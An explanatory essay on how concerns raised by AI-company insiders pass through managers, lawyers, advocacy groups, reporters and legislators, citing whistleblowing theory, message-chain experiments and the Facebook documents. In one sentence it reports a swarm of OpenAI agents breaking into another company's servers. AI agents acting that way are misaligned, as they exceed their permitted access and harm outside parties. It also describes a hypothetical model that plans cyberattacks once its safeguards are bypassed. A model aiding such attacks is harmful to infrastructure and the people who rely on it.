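# How concerns from inside AI labs reach the public through intermediaries

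## Who speaks, who passes it on, and what can change on the way

People who work at artificial intelligence companies sometimes believe that something there is dangerous or wrong. They usually tell a manager, a lawyer, a support organisation or a reporter first, and the public eventually reads someone else's account of the concern. An insider is a current or former employee or contractor of a company who has a concern about it. An intermediary is any person or body that passes an insider's concern on to others. The press calls many insiders whistleblowers, meaning people who report suspected wrongdoing or danger, but the law protects only some of them.

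Intermediaries can report an insider's concern word for word even if it is mistaken, or distort it even if it is sound.

### One concern, handed on

*Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) describes a hypothetical case in which an AI company trains a new model, and a routine internal test shows that, with some effort to get past its safeguards, the model will plan and execute cyberattacks. The testers believe these attacks could do tens of millions of dollars of damage and cripple critical infrastructure. Under pressure to match its competitors, the company adds safeguards that its own employees think are easy to circumvent, and it misrepresents the test results in public. In the paper, an employee goes to a government agency. Suppose instead that one of the testers tries to reach the public through intermediaries.

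The tester starts with her manager. In research on whistleblowers published in Board Agenda, a corporate governance magazine, 52% first told their line manager and 22% told higher management. The manager decides whether the concern goes up the company or stops with him. He wants the release to go smoothly, but he may also want the flaw fixed, and he may know of a repair under way that she has not heard about. If nothing happens, she tries again. At the third attempt, in the same research, 35% of people went outside the organisation and 25% raised a formal grievance. Vandekerckhove and Phillips, in *Whistleblowing as a protracted process*, used 868 cases from a British advice line to study whistleblowing as a series of attempts, whereas earlier research had mostly treated it as a single decision. So the tester has probably reworded her concern two or three times, for people with different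 jobs, before any outsider hears it.

Next she sees a lawyer. Attorney–client privilege bars lawyers from disclosing what clients tell them when seeking advice (The Signals Network, *Tech Whistleblowing Essentials Whistleblowers Glossary*, 2021), so the insider herself still decides what goes further. The lawyer wants to keep her out of trouble and to have a claim that will stand up if the company punishes her, so part of the advice will be about what to leave out.

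Support organisations work alongside lawyers but have aims of their own. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit that refers insiders to specialised lawyers, arranges anonymous consultations with technical experts for people who want to test a worry without revealing anything confidential, and campaigns for legislation. The initiative's founder, Karl Koch, wrote *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an October 2026 commentary attacking voluntary self-policing, with Amber Scorah and a third co-author. Scorah had earlier been president of Lioness, a firm that helps workers place their stories in national news outlets and that contributed to the *Media* guide in Tech Worker Handbook, an online manual for technology employees. People in these roles want the insider to be safe and heard, but a vivid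 case also helps them campaign or persuade an editor, and a narrow technical complaint may not.

The next intermediary is the reporter. Tech Worker Handbook's *Working with the Press* cautions insiders that reporters have different incentives from theirs. Both may want change, but the reporter's business is revealing information. Journalists may receive dozens of tips a day, so Tech Worker Handbook's *Making Contact With a Journalist* recommends a brief, catchy subject line. The reporter therefore first sees the tester's evaluation as one line in an inbox, which leaves little room for its caveats.

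If the reporter is interested, the reporter and the tester agree on terms. The reporter may quote her by name if they speak on the record, but on background may only use what she supplies without attributing it to her. They may also agree to an embargo, which delays publication until a set time. The reporter then looks for colleagues who can confirm the story and, usually near the end, asks the company for comment. The finished article therefore contains material that the tester did not supply, including her employer's reply, and she does not choose the headline. After publication, she has no say in whether editors elsewhere rewrite the article or readers share it.

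A legislator may pick up the concern from there, or hear it from her directly. *Whistleblower Best Practices for Working with Congress*, guidance from the Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds, which advises the US House of Representatives, says that congressional offices have far more work than they can handle and are not required to work with whistleblowers. A member planning a bill or hearing has an obvious reason to prefer a case that fits it. Congress also cannot give her legal advice. The office's *Congress' Obligations When Working With Whistleblowers* tells staff that they may recommend a knowledgeable lawyer before she shares restricted documents, which sends the concern back several steps.

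Few real concerns follow this order, but the general direction does seem to hold. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) uses a random sample from lists of notable whistleblowers, with cases from 1978 to 2020. Half of the first reports went to someone inside the organisation, and at least 83% of the last reports went to someone outside it.

### Documents, observations and forecasts

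The tester may share a document, such as the evaluation report, or something she witnessed, such as the team deciding to go ahead. She may also share a judgement or forecast, for example that attackers will beat the safeguards within weeks. Releasing the report would be a disclosure, because it would make new information public. The forecast is a warning, which may not reveal any new facts.

An outsider can authenticate a document by comparing it with other papers from the same company, examining its dates and authorship, and asking the company whether it is genuine. Authentication doesn't show that the contents are true or complete, since a later test may have superseded an earlier one. To check an observation, the outsider needs another person who was present or a note from the time, and some assurance that the insider was in a position to see what she describes. A forecast about next year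 can't be tested until then, but the outsider can confirm that the insider made it and how firmly, examine her reasons, and ask other specialists who have seen the same test results whether they draw the same conclusion.

Real statements mix observations with judgements. In October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. An Associated Press report, carried by ABC News as *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), quotes both sides. Korbak said that the reason he heard for his dismissal was the way he communicated with METR, a non-profit evaluator that OpenAI had brought in after a swarm of its AI agents broke into another company's servers. That is an observation, which the person who spoke to him could confirm or deny. Balesni wrote that he believed the three had lost their jobs for putting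 safety ahead of OpenAI's near-term interests, which is a judgement about motive. OpenAI's reply, that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", concerns the same motive and is no easier for an outsider to check. The three also published a letter, so readers can check what they wrote, but not whether their account is correct.

The information that is easiest to check tends to be the most dangerous to pass on. A Facebook whistleblower's advice, republished by Reader Supported News as *How to Blow the Whistle on Facebook*, ranks the risks: speaking internally, or anonymously to the press, endangers the whistleblower's current job; speaking publicly endangers their future career; and handing over documents invites lawsuits.

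### Distortion, amplification and loss

Distortion occurs when a later version of an insider's statement changes what is claimed, who claims it, or how confidently. For example, a tester might say that a skilled attacker could probably get past a model's safeguards, and a headline might then read that staff have confirmed the model will black out cities.

Amplification is growth in a message's reach or apparent weight without any new evidence. For example, if nine websites rewrite one newspaper's article, a reader who sees all ten may think that ten newsrooms have established the facts. Corroboration does add evidence, because it is confirmation by someone with independent access to the facts.

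Loss occurs when a fact, a qualification or a request drops out on the way to the public. The tester asked for a two-week delay and an outside test, but readers of the coverage learn only that she was alarmed.

None of these changes is always a fault. Insiders go to the press because they want amplification. Some loss of detail is deliberate and protects them. The Tech Worker Handbook urges sources to agree in advance on how the article will describe them, for example as "a former employee". Readers then cannot tell whether that person ran the test or only heard about it. Distortion can understate a claim as well as exaggerate it, as when a spokesperson describes a specific safety complaint as a difference of opinion.

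### Contracts, pay and what the law protects

Some information is lost before anyone speaks because insiders have signed agreements that limit what they can say. A non-disclosure agreement forbids revealing confidential information. A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticising the company, even on the basis of public facts. Truth is a defence against a defamation claim, but, as Tech Worker Handbook's *Non-Disclosure Agreements (NDAs)* explains, a company can still sue over a true statement if the speaker signed a non-disparagement agreement.

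Many such clauses would fail in court, and none can lawfully stop a US employee from reporting a violation of federal law to the government. The threat of a lawsuit still deters employees, since even a successful defence takes money and time. The news site Insider reviewed 36 agreements from technology workers in 2021 and found a non-disparagement clause in every separation agreement. More than two-thirds of the workers were not sure what their agreements stopped them from saying. The Tech Worker Handbook says that consulting a lawyer about private company matters never breaches a non-disclosure agreement.

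Pay also ties employees to their company. AI companies pay staff partly in equity (shares or rights to shares), which usually vests, or becomes the employee's own, in portions over several years. Someone who leaves early typically forfeits the unvested part. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported median total pay of about $557,000 a year for engineers at Anthropic, with 44–57% of it in equity. A sudden departure can cut off that equity, worth roughly $245,000 to $317,000 a year. Until an outcry in 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements put even vested equity at stake. Foreign employees may also lose a visa that depends on the job.

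A mandatory arbitration clause in a contract sends disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. An insider whom the company has punished may still win in arbitration, but the proceedings are largely secret, so they may leave no public record of what she reported.

A protected disclosure is a report that the law shields from retaliation because of what it concerns and who receives it. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), protection usually requires the whistleblower to raise an appropriate topic and follow the established reporting route. That route rarely includes newspapers. Ganz and Koch, who want much stronger laws, describe protection for disclosures to the public as unprecedented in the United States and advise against asking for it.

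The tester's problem is the subject of her report. Bullock and Arnold say it is highly uncertain whether her company has broken any law, and they doubt that she could do anything if it fired her for telling a government agency in confidence. According to LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, the main California statute covers reports of legal violations but not serious dangers that break no rule. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, found the same limit in most other states, except New York, and found that federal law generally protects private-sector staff only when they report specific kinds of wrongdoing. A newer California law covers some AI dangers, but only catastrophic ones, such as a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* gives the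 example of an employee revealing early on that chatbots can foster emotional attachment and contribute to psychotic episodes, which would probably not qualify.

One reason to limit protection to reports of conduct that is illegal or close to it is that a court can check such a report against a rule, whereas a forecast is mostly opinion. Another is that companies have legitimate secrets, and Bullock and Arnold accept that too broad a law could let a disgruntled employee pass them to a competitor. They expect that even the federal bill they favour would not protect people who report highly speculative future harms.

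The gap in legal protection can change what employees say as well as keep them silent. Whistleblowing International Network's *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees* points out that AI employees have to rely on patchy state laws or try to make their concerns relevant to securities law. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* says that staff of publicly traded companies may have protection if what they reveal implicates shareholder fraud. If the tester's employer is publicly traded, a careful lawyer might therefore put the misleading public statement first in her complaint and the cyberattacks last, which would change her emphasis even if every sentence were true.

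### Setting the versions side by side

A reader can find such changes by comparing the insider's own words with each later version, noting what changed, and asking whether repetition added evidence. For example, the Wall Street Journal broke the story of the OpenAI dismissals on 1 October 2026. Two days later, *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026), a post on the small news blog Bot Mutiny, listed four outlets that had based their reports on the Journal's, including Fox Business (Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*). Five outlets had therefore run the story based on one newsroom's reporting, and the blog had found no statement from the researchers in the coverage it reviewed.

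By 9 October the researchers' letter and OpenAI's response were public, and they added evidence. Both sides now confirmed the dismissals but contradicted each other about the cause. The framing had also changed. Fox Business's headline described the researchers as "accused of sharing confidential company information", which is the company's side. The headline on the ABC News version referred to a "dispute over AI risks", a description that is closer to the researchers' side and that OpenAI rejects.

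Three days later Koch and his co-authors wrote that OpenAI had "reportedly fired people for allegedly sharing information with evaluators". The claim is hedged, but it fits Korbak best. According to the same article, Balesni had heard that he talked too much to outside safety organisations, and Wang said that she had opened an executive's email by accident and reported it within minutes. Merging three different stories into one is a small distortion in an opinion piece by people with a declared cause, and the details that correct it appear a few lines further down.

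A comparison like this cannot settle why OpenAI fired anyone. It also requires the insider's actual words, which often only the reporter has when a source is anonymous. A concern that never left the company leaves no text to compare. Beri and Baker acknowledge the same limitation in their sample, which contains only people whose reports succeeded, because failed reports and decisions to stay silent often never become public. A tester may stay silent because her contract deterred her, or equally because her manager listened and fixed the problem. A collection of public cases leaves out problems fixed this way, so it will tend to make companies' internal channels look worse than they are.

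## What theory and experiments say about messages passed through several hands

Public cases leave out the insiders who stayed silent, but theories of whistleblowing and risk communication predict who will speak and what a message will lose on its way to the public. Researchers have tested some of these predictions by passing along a known text and comparing later versions with the original.

### Who speaks, and when

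The economist Albert Hirschman, in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), argued that members of a declining organisation can either leave, which he called exit, or complain in the hope of improving things, which he called voice. Loyalty makes people slower to leave and more likely to try voice first. Applied to AI companies, the theory predicts that worried employees with good offers elsewhere will tend to leave rather than complain, unless unvested equity or belief in the company's mission keeps them. If they leave quietly, the public has to guess why.

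*Organizational Commitment and Whistle-Blowing* (1994) surveyed a national sample of management accountants and found that the moderately committed were the most likely to intend to report wrongdoing. If the same holds at AI companies, the most and least committed staff will be scarce among public critics. But the study measured stated intentions, which may differ from behavior.

In *Organizational Dissidence*, the management researchers Near and Miceli treat whistleblowing as a sequence of four decisions. An observer decides whether an activity is illegal, immoral or illegitimate, and then whether to report it. The organisation decides whether to stop the activity and whether to punish the person who reported it. Near and Miceli argue that whether people expect a report to work matters more than whether they expect retaliation. They cite a survey of US federal employees in which about 80%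 named effectiveness as one of their two most important motives, while about 40% named protection from retaliation. Staff at AI companies may weigh the two differently, since US private employers can usually dismiss people more easily than the government can.

Miceli and Near (1985), in *Characteristics of Organizational Climate and Perceived Wrongdoing Associated with Whistle-Blowing Decisions*, used questionnaires from nearly 8,600 employees of 15 organisations. Employees who had observed wrongdoing were more likely to report it if it was serious and they had convincing evidence. A tester with results showing that a model failed an evaluation should therefore be more likely to speak up than a colleague who only expects next year's model to be dangerous, and forecasts should be less common outside the company than inside it.

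The economist Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, wanted to explain why revolutions that look inevitable afterwards surprise almost everyone at the time. His answer is that people who dislike a government hide their views while the opposition looks weak. In his model each person weighs reputation against integrity. Translated to a company, an employee sides publicly with the critics when

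F(S) + N(x) > f(1 − S) + N(1 − x).

S is the share of colleagues she expects to side with the critics, and x is her private view, from 0 (entirely with management) to 1 (entirely with the critics). F is the social reward for joining the critics, and f is the social reward for staying with management. Each reward grows with the size of that side. N is the satisfaction of saying what she believes. As S rises, people with milder private doubts start to speak.

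Suppose five engineers will speak once 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 colleagues respectively have spoken. The first speaks unprompted and the rest follow one by one. If the second engineer instead waits for two colleagues, only the first ever speaks, although private opinions have barely changed. Applied to AI companies, Kuran's model predicts long silences broken by sudden clusters of criticism, and silence would be weak evidence of how content employees were. *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* (2019) tested the model with computer simulations and describes such cascades as possible but rare, so these clusters should be uncommon.

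The colleagues who publicly agreed with the AI insider Jacob Coxon may have felt able to speak once someone else had. But agreement can also be insincere. Kuran notes that many of the Shah of Iran's supporters switched to Khomeini's side as the Shah's defeat became more likely.

Kuran disagrees with Near and Miceli about why people speak up. Kuran assumes that one person has so little influence on the outcome that she ignores that influence when deciding, whereas Near and Miceli treat the hope of changing something as central. Kuran's assumption fits the five-hundredth person to sign a letter better than it fits a tester who has the only copy of a report.

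### What gets past the intermediaries

Gatekeeping theory treats news as what remains after reporters and editors have rejected most of the available stories. Framing is the choice of what to stress in the stories they keep. A newspaper can present the tester's complaint as a safety failure, a workplace dispute or a leak without changing any facts. These ideas predict that a concern backed by a document and involving a visible conflict is more likely to be reported than one that consists of a probability estimate, and that the article will fit a kind of story readers already know.

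Framing can change how dangerous AI seems. *Media amplification, model source cues, and expectancy violation in public acceptance* reports an experiment on using generative AI for health advice. Perceived risk was higher after coverage that stressed risks than after coverage that stressed benefits. The effect was large (partial η² = 0.195), with framing accounting for about a fifth of the variation that the other experimental factors left unexplained. The experiment concerned coverage of a technology, so it doesn't show how readers judge a particular insider.

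Information can be filtered before a reporter is involved. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) describes how the US Environmental Protection Agency assessed the fumigant ethylene dibromide in 1984. The agency concentrated on contaminated food and groundwater because the public was worried about them, although it knew that leaded petrol was also a significant source of exposure, through the air. Politicians and the press therefore heard from the start about the food and water but not about the air.

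Kasperson and colleagues call scientists, agencies, activist groups, news media and circles of friends "amplification stations". Each station receives a message, strengthens some parts, weakens or drops others, and sends on a new message. They name four features of information that affect the public response: its volume, how much people dispute it, how dramatic it is, and the symbols attached to it. They say events also act as signals, so that when officials resign on grounds of conscience, people conclude that the managers are concealing the risks and cannot be trusted.

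This predicts that a resignation on principle from an AI company will raise concern even if the letter contains no new fact. The company's rebuttal may raise concern further, because visible disagreement makes people doubt that anyone understands the hazard. It also predicts that familiar harms will get less attention than their size deserves, as happened with smoking and indoor radon, according to the paper.

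Because the framework covers both strengthening and weakening, it can accommodate almost any result after the fact. Kasperson and colleagues called it "fledgling" and left open whether a full theory would ever predict particular public responses. They also rejected the idea of a "true" risk that distorted versions could be measured against. Comparing versions of a message can avoid that dispute by using the insider's own words as the baseline.

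### Chains of strangers

Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015) tested part of this framework in *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*. They set up 15 chains and analysed up to ten people in each. The first person spent three minutes reading each of six media articles about triclosan, a controversial antibacterial agent. That person then discussed triclosan face to face with the second, who discussed it with the third, and so on. The researchers recorded the conversations and tracked 61 possible pieces of information.

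In the chain the researchers present as typical, the first person mentioned 30 pieces of information. Thirteen reached the second person and only three reached the end, all distorted. Later participants added seven new pieces, two of which reached the end. Across all chains, losses were heaviest at the start, and after that each piece had about a 20% chance of disappearing at each hand-off. The chains also diverged in topic, with one ending up focused on Greenpeace protests and another on breastfeeding.

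By the tenth person in the chain, about 24% of the original number of negative statements remained, against 11% of the positive ones, according to curves the researchers fitted to the data. People who considered triclosan more dangerous tended to pass on a more alarming message, though the correlation was modest (0.25). Listeners shifted their views about 45% of the way towards the slant of what they heard. In the researchers' simulations of longer chains, messages drifted towards what the group already believed. A warning about AI should therefore become more alarming among worried people and milder among sceptics.

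In *Bad News Has Wings*, Jagiello and Hills (2018) ran 14 similar chains with 154 people, who wrote messages instead of talking. Half the chains concerned nuclear energy, which people dread, and half concerned food additives, which they dread less. Messages about nuclear energy became significantly more negative along the chain, but those about additives did not. Each chain split into two branches at the sixth position, and in one branch the sixth person also read the original articles. This cut the share of distorted statements from 61% to 20%. It did not significantly reduce the negative slant, although with only seven nuclear chains the experiment could have been too small to detect a modest improvement.

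A study of a single hand-off weakens the case that alarm grows as messages are passed on. In *Acute Stress Reduces the Social Amplification of Risk Perception*, Popovic, Bentele and colleagues (2020) asked 146 people to read about triclosan and write a message informing someone else. Among unstressed participants, negative statements rose from 36% of the articles to 43% of the messages, and positive statements rose from 9% to 13%. The negative share of non-neutral statements went from about 80% to 77%. These participants mainly dropped neutral material, which made the message more opinionated without tilting it further towards danger. Participants who first did a stressful public-speaking task passed on fewer negative statements than the others.

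False reassurance can spread faster than true warnings. In *Collective communication and behaviour in response to uncertain 'Danger' in network experiments*, players could signal "safe" or "danger" to their neighbours when a simulated disaster might be coming. Safe signals spread faster than danger signals, whether or not they were true. *Individual and collective learning in groups facing danger* repeated such a game over several rounds. False safe signals spread further in the first round, but true warnings did better in later rounds. The players exchanged signals without giving reasons, so the results are better evidence about willingness to raise an alarm than about what happens to an argument. Still, they count against any general rule that bad news spreads best.

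### Press officers and journalists

*The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 press releases from 20 leading British universities with the underlying journal articles and with 668 resulting news stories. A claim counted as exaggerated if it went beyond the journal article. Between 33% and 40% of the releases contained exaggerated claims, depending on the type of claim.

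| Type of exaggeration | News stories exaggerated when the release was | News stories exaggerated when the release was not |
|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 58% | 17% |
| Cause inferred from a correlation | 81% | 18% |
| Animal or laboratory results applied to humans | 86% | 10% |

Most of the exaggeration in the news was already in the universities' press releases. For an insider's concern, the equivalent might be an advocacy group's summary or a publicist's pitch. Exaggerated releases were not significantly more likely to get coverage, and the study found no evidence that caveats reduced coverage. The study was observational, however, and a press officer and a reporter might independently overstate a finding because it is exciting.

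Journalists also add certainty. *Causal interpretation of correlational studies* matched 100 headlines from a German medical news service to press releases. Of the headlines, 78 stated flatly that one thing caused another, but only 32 of those 78 had a press release that made an equally strong claim.

*Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019) reports a randomised trial of whether caution in press releases carries through to the news. The trial covered 312 releases from nine British press offices, which led to 2,257 news items. For randomly chosen releases, the researchers suggested wording that matched the strength of the evidence, an explicit statement about whether the study could show cause and effect, or both. The offices could refuse, and many of the other releases were already cautious, so the randomised comparison shows only a small effect: 56% of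 news headlines matched the evidence, against 52% without the suggested wording. When the releases are sorted by what they actually contained, the figures are 60% with careful wording and 32% without, but that comparison is no longer randomised. Careful wording did not reduce news coverage, which was 55% in both randomised groups.

The explicit statements carried over into the news less often than the careful wording did. When a release contained one, only 20% of the news items did too. An insider who wants a qualification repeated would probably do better to build it into the main claim ("may", "in one test") than to add it as a separate sentence.

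### One qualification, four hand-offs

Suppose, for illustration, that the tester's statement contains the qualification "only with considerable effort", and that each intermediary keeps it with probability 0.7. It passes from her to a lawyer, an advocacy group, a reporter and a website that rewrites the reporter's article. The chance that it survives all four hand-offs is

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.24.

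So three readers in four would never see it, even though each intermediary had a 70% chance of keeping it. If one of the four hand-offs kept it only 20% of the time, the rate Adams and colleagues found for explicit statements, the chance of it reaching a reader would fall to 0.2 × 0.7³, or about 7%. If the last writer instead worked directly from the tester's statement, the chance would return to 70%.

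The calculation assumes that all qualifications are equally likely to be lost. If half instead survive each hand-off with probability 0.95 and half with probability 0.45, the average at the first hand-off is still 0.7, but about 43% now survive all four, because those left after the early losses are mostly the more durable ones. Losses in the triclosan chains were also heaviest at the start.

Chains of AI models show the same pattern. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) passed an invented 195-word news article about library renovations through 100 successive calls to Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash, and repeated this 100 times. In each call, they asked the model to share the important parts with the next one. Of 26 marked details, about nine survived on average, and most of the loss came within the first 20 steps. The place name always survived. Half of the hedged phrases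 were gone after one step, and quotations and percentages lasted only slightly longer.

But the models also made some texts sound less certain. Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten versions of a text about artificial sweeteners, ranging from very tentative to absolutely sure, and all ten ended up at about the same moderate level of confidence. Such a chain would make a cautious insider sound surer than she was and an alarmed one sound calmer. Readers rated texts from the end of the chains more credible than the originals but recalled fewer facts. No news story goes through 100 rewrites, and an instruction to share the important parts invites cutting, but the hedges disappeared early enough that a short chain could remove them too.

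### Ten outlets or two witnesses

Probability theory can put numbers on the difference between repetition and corroboration. Suppose, again for illustration, that a reader gives a 20% chance to the claim that a company hid a failed safety test. That is odds of 1 to 4. An insider then says that it did. The reader judges that an insider would be four times as likely to say this if it were true as if it were false. This figure is the likelihood ratio, and Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by it:

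1/4 × 4 = 1, which is even odds, or 50%.

Ten outlets now repeat the insider's statement without checking it. They would repeat it whether it was true or false, so each repetition has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the probability stays at 50%. If a second, equally reliable insider who independently witnessed the events confirms the claim, the odds become 1/4 × 4 × 4 = 4, or a probability of 80%. A reader who mistook the ten outlets for ten independent witnesses would multiply the starting odds of 1/4 by 4 ten times and get odds of about 262,000 to 1.

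Kasperson and colleagues note that people tend to believe a factual statement more after hearing it several times, especially from different sources. This is sensible when the sources have separate access to the facts, but a mistake when five outlets all rely on one newspaper's reporting, as happened with the OpenAI dismissals.

In many real cases, the sources are only partly independent. A colleague who speaks up after hearing the first insider's account might deserve a likelihood ratio of 1.5, which would raise the probability from 50% to 60%. Findings from two testers who have never met are not independent if both rely on the same faulty evaluation. An outlet that examines the document or finds its own source adds evidence, even if its article reads much like the others.

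A second source may also help the message arrive intact. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study of cultural evolution* describes an experiment in which people were better at passing on what they had learned after learning once from each of two people than after learning twice from the same person.

### From strangers to reporters

Reporters have advantages over the people in the experimental chains. Participants in the triclosan study knew almost nothing about the subject and passed on what they remembered of a conversation. Reporters can keep notes, ask for the document, call the insider back and put the claim to the company, and they have reputations to lose. In Jagiello and Hills's experiment, people who knew more about the subject wrote less negative messages, so a specialist reporter may resist some of the drift towards alarm.

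Participants in the laboratory experiments, however, had little to gain from changing the message. An insider's lawyer, a campaigning group and the company's spokesperson all have much to gain, and they may want to change it in different ways. The press-release studies come closer to these conditions, but they mostly follow research that universities wanted to publicise, and no employer was trying to rebut it.

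Calling the source back is like what Jagiello and Hills did when they showed people the original articles again. That reduced errors much more clearly than slant. So an article by a reporter with good access should get most of the facts right but still reflect her or her source's view of how alarming they are. The websites that rewrite the article and the people who share it from memory are much more like the strangers in the chains, so factual errors should build up mainly after the first article appears.

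## The Facebook documents: comparing a leak with the coverage of it

Readers can rarely check whether a news story presents an insider's facts accurately, because they cannot see what the reporter saw. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a product manager at Facebook, gave tens of thousands of pages of internal documents to a newspaper, a regulator, Congress and eventually dozens of other newsrooms. Some of those pages later became public, so readers can partly check the coverage by tracing a single finding from the original survey question to its discussion in the Senate.

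### From a hiking trail to the Senate

Facebook hired Haugen in 2019 to work on protecting elections. In early December 2020 she met Jeff Horwitz, a technology reporter at the Wall Street Journal, on a hiking trail in Oakland, California. She told Ben Smith of the New York Times, in a column reprinted by Deccan Herald, that she had "auditioned" Horwitz and chose him partly because he was less sensationalist than her other options. She also liked his reporting on Facebook's role in spreading violent Hindu nationalism in India. Over the following months she photographed research reports, presentations and staff discussions on her work screen. She left the company in May 2021.

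Lawyers at Whistleblower Aid, a non-profit that represents insiders, helped her file complaints with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what listed companies tell investors. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Just what are the 'Facebook Papers'?*, she alleged that Facebook put profits ahead of safety and hid its research from investors and the public. She therefore brought her concerns about teenagers and ethnic violence to the SEC as a claim that Facebook had misled shareholders, which securities law covers.

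The Journal's series, the Facebook Files, began on 13 September 2021 and ran to 11 major articles, which at first did not name Haugen. That month she also approached the office of Senator Richard Blumenthal. He quoted her documents on 30 September at a Senate subcommittee hearing with Antigone Davis, Facebook's head of safety (transcript in Rev, *Facebook Head of Safety Testimony on Mental Health Effects*, 2021). Haugen revealed her name on the CBS programme 60 Minutes on 3 October and testified to the same subcommittee two days later.

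### Who held the documents and who set the date

On 7 October a communications firm founded by Bill Burton, a former aide to Barack Obama, invited Horwitz and two of his editors to a video call with rival newsrooms. Haugen offered the group redacted copies of the documents, under an embargo date that the group would choose. One of the Journal's editors said, "This is a little awkward," and the Journal's team left before the call ended. Seventeen American outlets eventually took part.

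Haugen, her lawyers and the newsrooms each controlled part of the release. Haugen decided which newsrooms to approach. Her lawyers removed the names of users and junior employees from her SEC filings and sent the redacted copies to Congress in stages, and the newsrooms received the same versions. The newsrooms chose to publish at 4 a.m. Pacific time on Monday 25 October, which gave them time to study the documents and Facebook time to respond. The Associated Press coordinated the American group and acted as liaison to a separate European one. *How Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen became the company's worst nightmare* (Morris, 2021) reports that some of the documents had also gone to five state attorneys general.

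A week before publication, a Facebook company account tweeted that more than 30 journalists were finishing a coordinated series under conditions and a schedule set by a public relations team, and called it an "orchestrated 'gotcha' campaign". The tweet was right that publicists had helped organise access and that the outlets had accepted an embargo, but the newsrooms set the schedule themselves. The Columbia Journalism Review (CJR) noted that Facebook, like almost every other major company, had embargoed information too.

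The outlets continued to compete. On the Friday before the agreed date, the New York Times published an article using documents it had obtained separately, and NBC News broke the embargo in response. The outlets' own reporting added some evidence, but they all worked from one woman's documents, so their articles were not 17 independent confirmations.

The Journal's conservative editorial page accused Haugen of seeking to censor political speech and pointed to Burton's role. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor who volunteered as her lawyer, said he brought Burton in in September, when the Journal's reporting was already under way. If so, the publicists could not have influenced what she copied, but they could have shaped how she was presented to the public in October. Groups backed by the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar started working with her that month. She said she accepted their help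 only for travel and similar expenses and otherwise lived on her own money, some of it from cryptocurrency.

### One in three teenage girls

The most widely reported finding concerned Instagram, which Facebook owns. It came from a survey that Facebook's researchers presented to colleagues in November 2019. Facebook released the slides with explanatory notes in September 2021 as *Instagram Teen Annotated Research Deck 1* (2019).

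The survey covered Instagram users in six countries, aged from 13 to over 65. Each person answered six randomly chosen yes-or-no questions about whether they had experienced a particular problem in the past 30 days, on Instagram or anywhere else. Anyone who answered yes at least once received follow-up questions about one of their problems. One follow-up question asked whether Instagram had made the problem a lot better, a little better, a little worse or a lot worse, or had no impact.

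Fewer than 150 teenage girls answered the follow-up questions about body image. *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram* (Raychoudhury, 2021), a rebuttal by Facebook's head of research, reports that 22% of them said Instagram had made things better and 45.5% said it had made no difference. The remaining 32.5%, at most 48 girls, said it had made things worse. Even for a random sample of 150, the margin of error would be about 7.5 percentage points either way, and this sample was not random.

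The denominator is girls who had already reported a body-image problem. The survey did not put the question to the others. Suppose, for illustration, that 40% of teenage girls had such a problem. The share of all girls who blamed Instagram for making it worse would then be

0.40 × 0.325 = 0.13,

or about one in eight.

*Facebook Knows Instagram Is Toxic for Teen Girls, Company Documents Show* (Wells, Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2021) brought the finding to the public on 14 September. By the end of the month, Connecticut Public (2021), a public broadcaster, had reworded it. The U.S. Senate transcript of the 30 September hearing shows senators questioning Davis about it.

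| Version | Wording | Which girls it covers | Opinion or effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey answers | Instagram made the problem "a little" or "a lot" worse | Those with a recent body-image problem | Opinion |
| Researchers' slide | "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls" | All | Effect |
| Wells and colleagues | The slide's sentence, with a note that it summarised research on girls "who experience the issues" | Those with the problem | Effect |
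| Raychoudhury | One in three girls with body-image issues reported feeling worse | Those with the problem | Opinion |
| Connecticut Public | "One in three teenage girls said Instagram makes their body image issues worse" | All | Opinion |
| Senator Amy Klobuchar | "Instagram worsens body image issues for one in three teenage girls" | All | Effect |
| Senator Cynthia Lummis | Just under a third of teen girls reported feeling worse about body image | All | Opinion |

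The biggest change happened inside Facebook. The researchers left the denominator off their slide and presented the girls' opinions as an effect, and Klobuchar's version is nearly identical. In its notes, the company called the causal language "myopic" and explained that staff often present such slides live, to colleagues who share their shorthand and can discuss the limitations. The presenter may well have given the caveats aloud, in which case no leaked document would contain them. Most exaggeration in British health news likewise began in the universities' press releases.

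Raychoudhury complained that the Journal had not made the denominator explicit. The article did state it, but in half a clause that a hurried reader could easily miss. It also quoted a more carefully worded slide from March 2020, in which 32% of teen girls said Instagram made them feel worse when they already felt bad about their bodies. Further down, the article reported that most teenagers could manage the effects of comparing themselves with others, that some studies had small samples, and that researchers were unsure what caused some of the results.

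The headline left out all of these qualifications. It called the whole app "toxic" when the result was about only one of the 12 problems on the slide, and it presented survey answers as established fact by using the word "knows".

The body of the article kept most of the facts from the documents. The headline and the missing denominator misled readers more than the press's other changes did.

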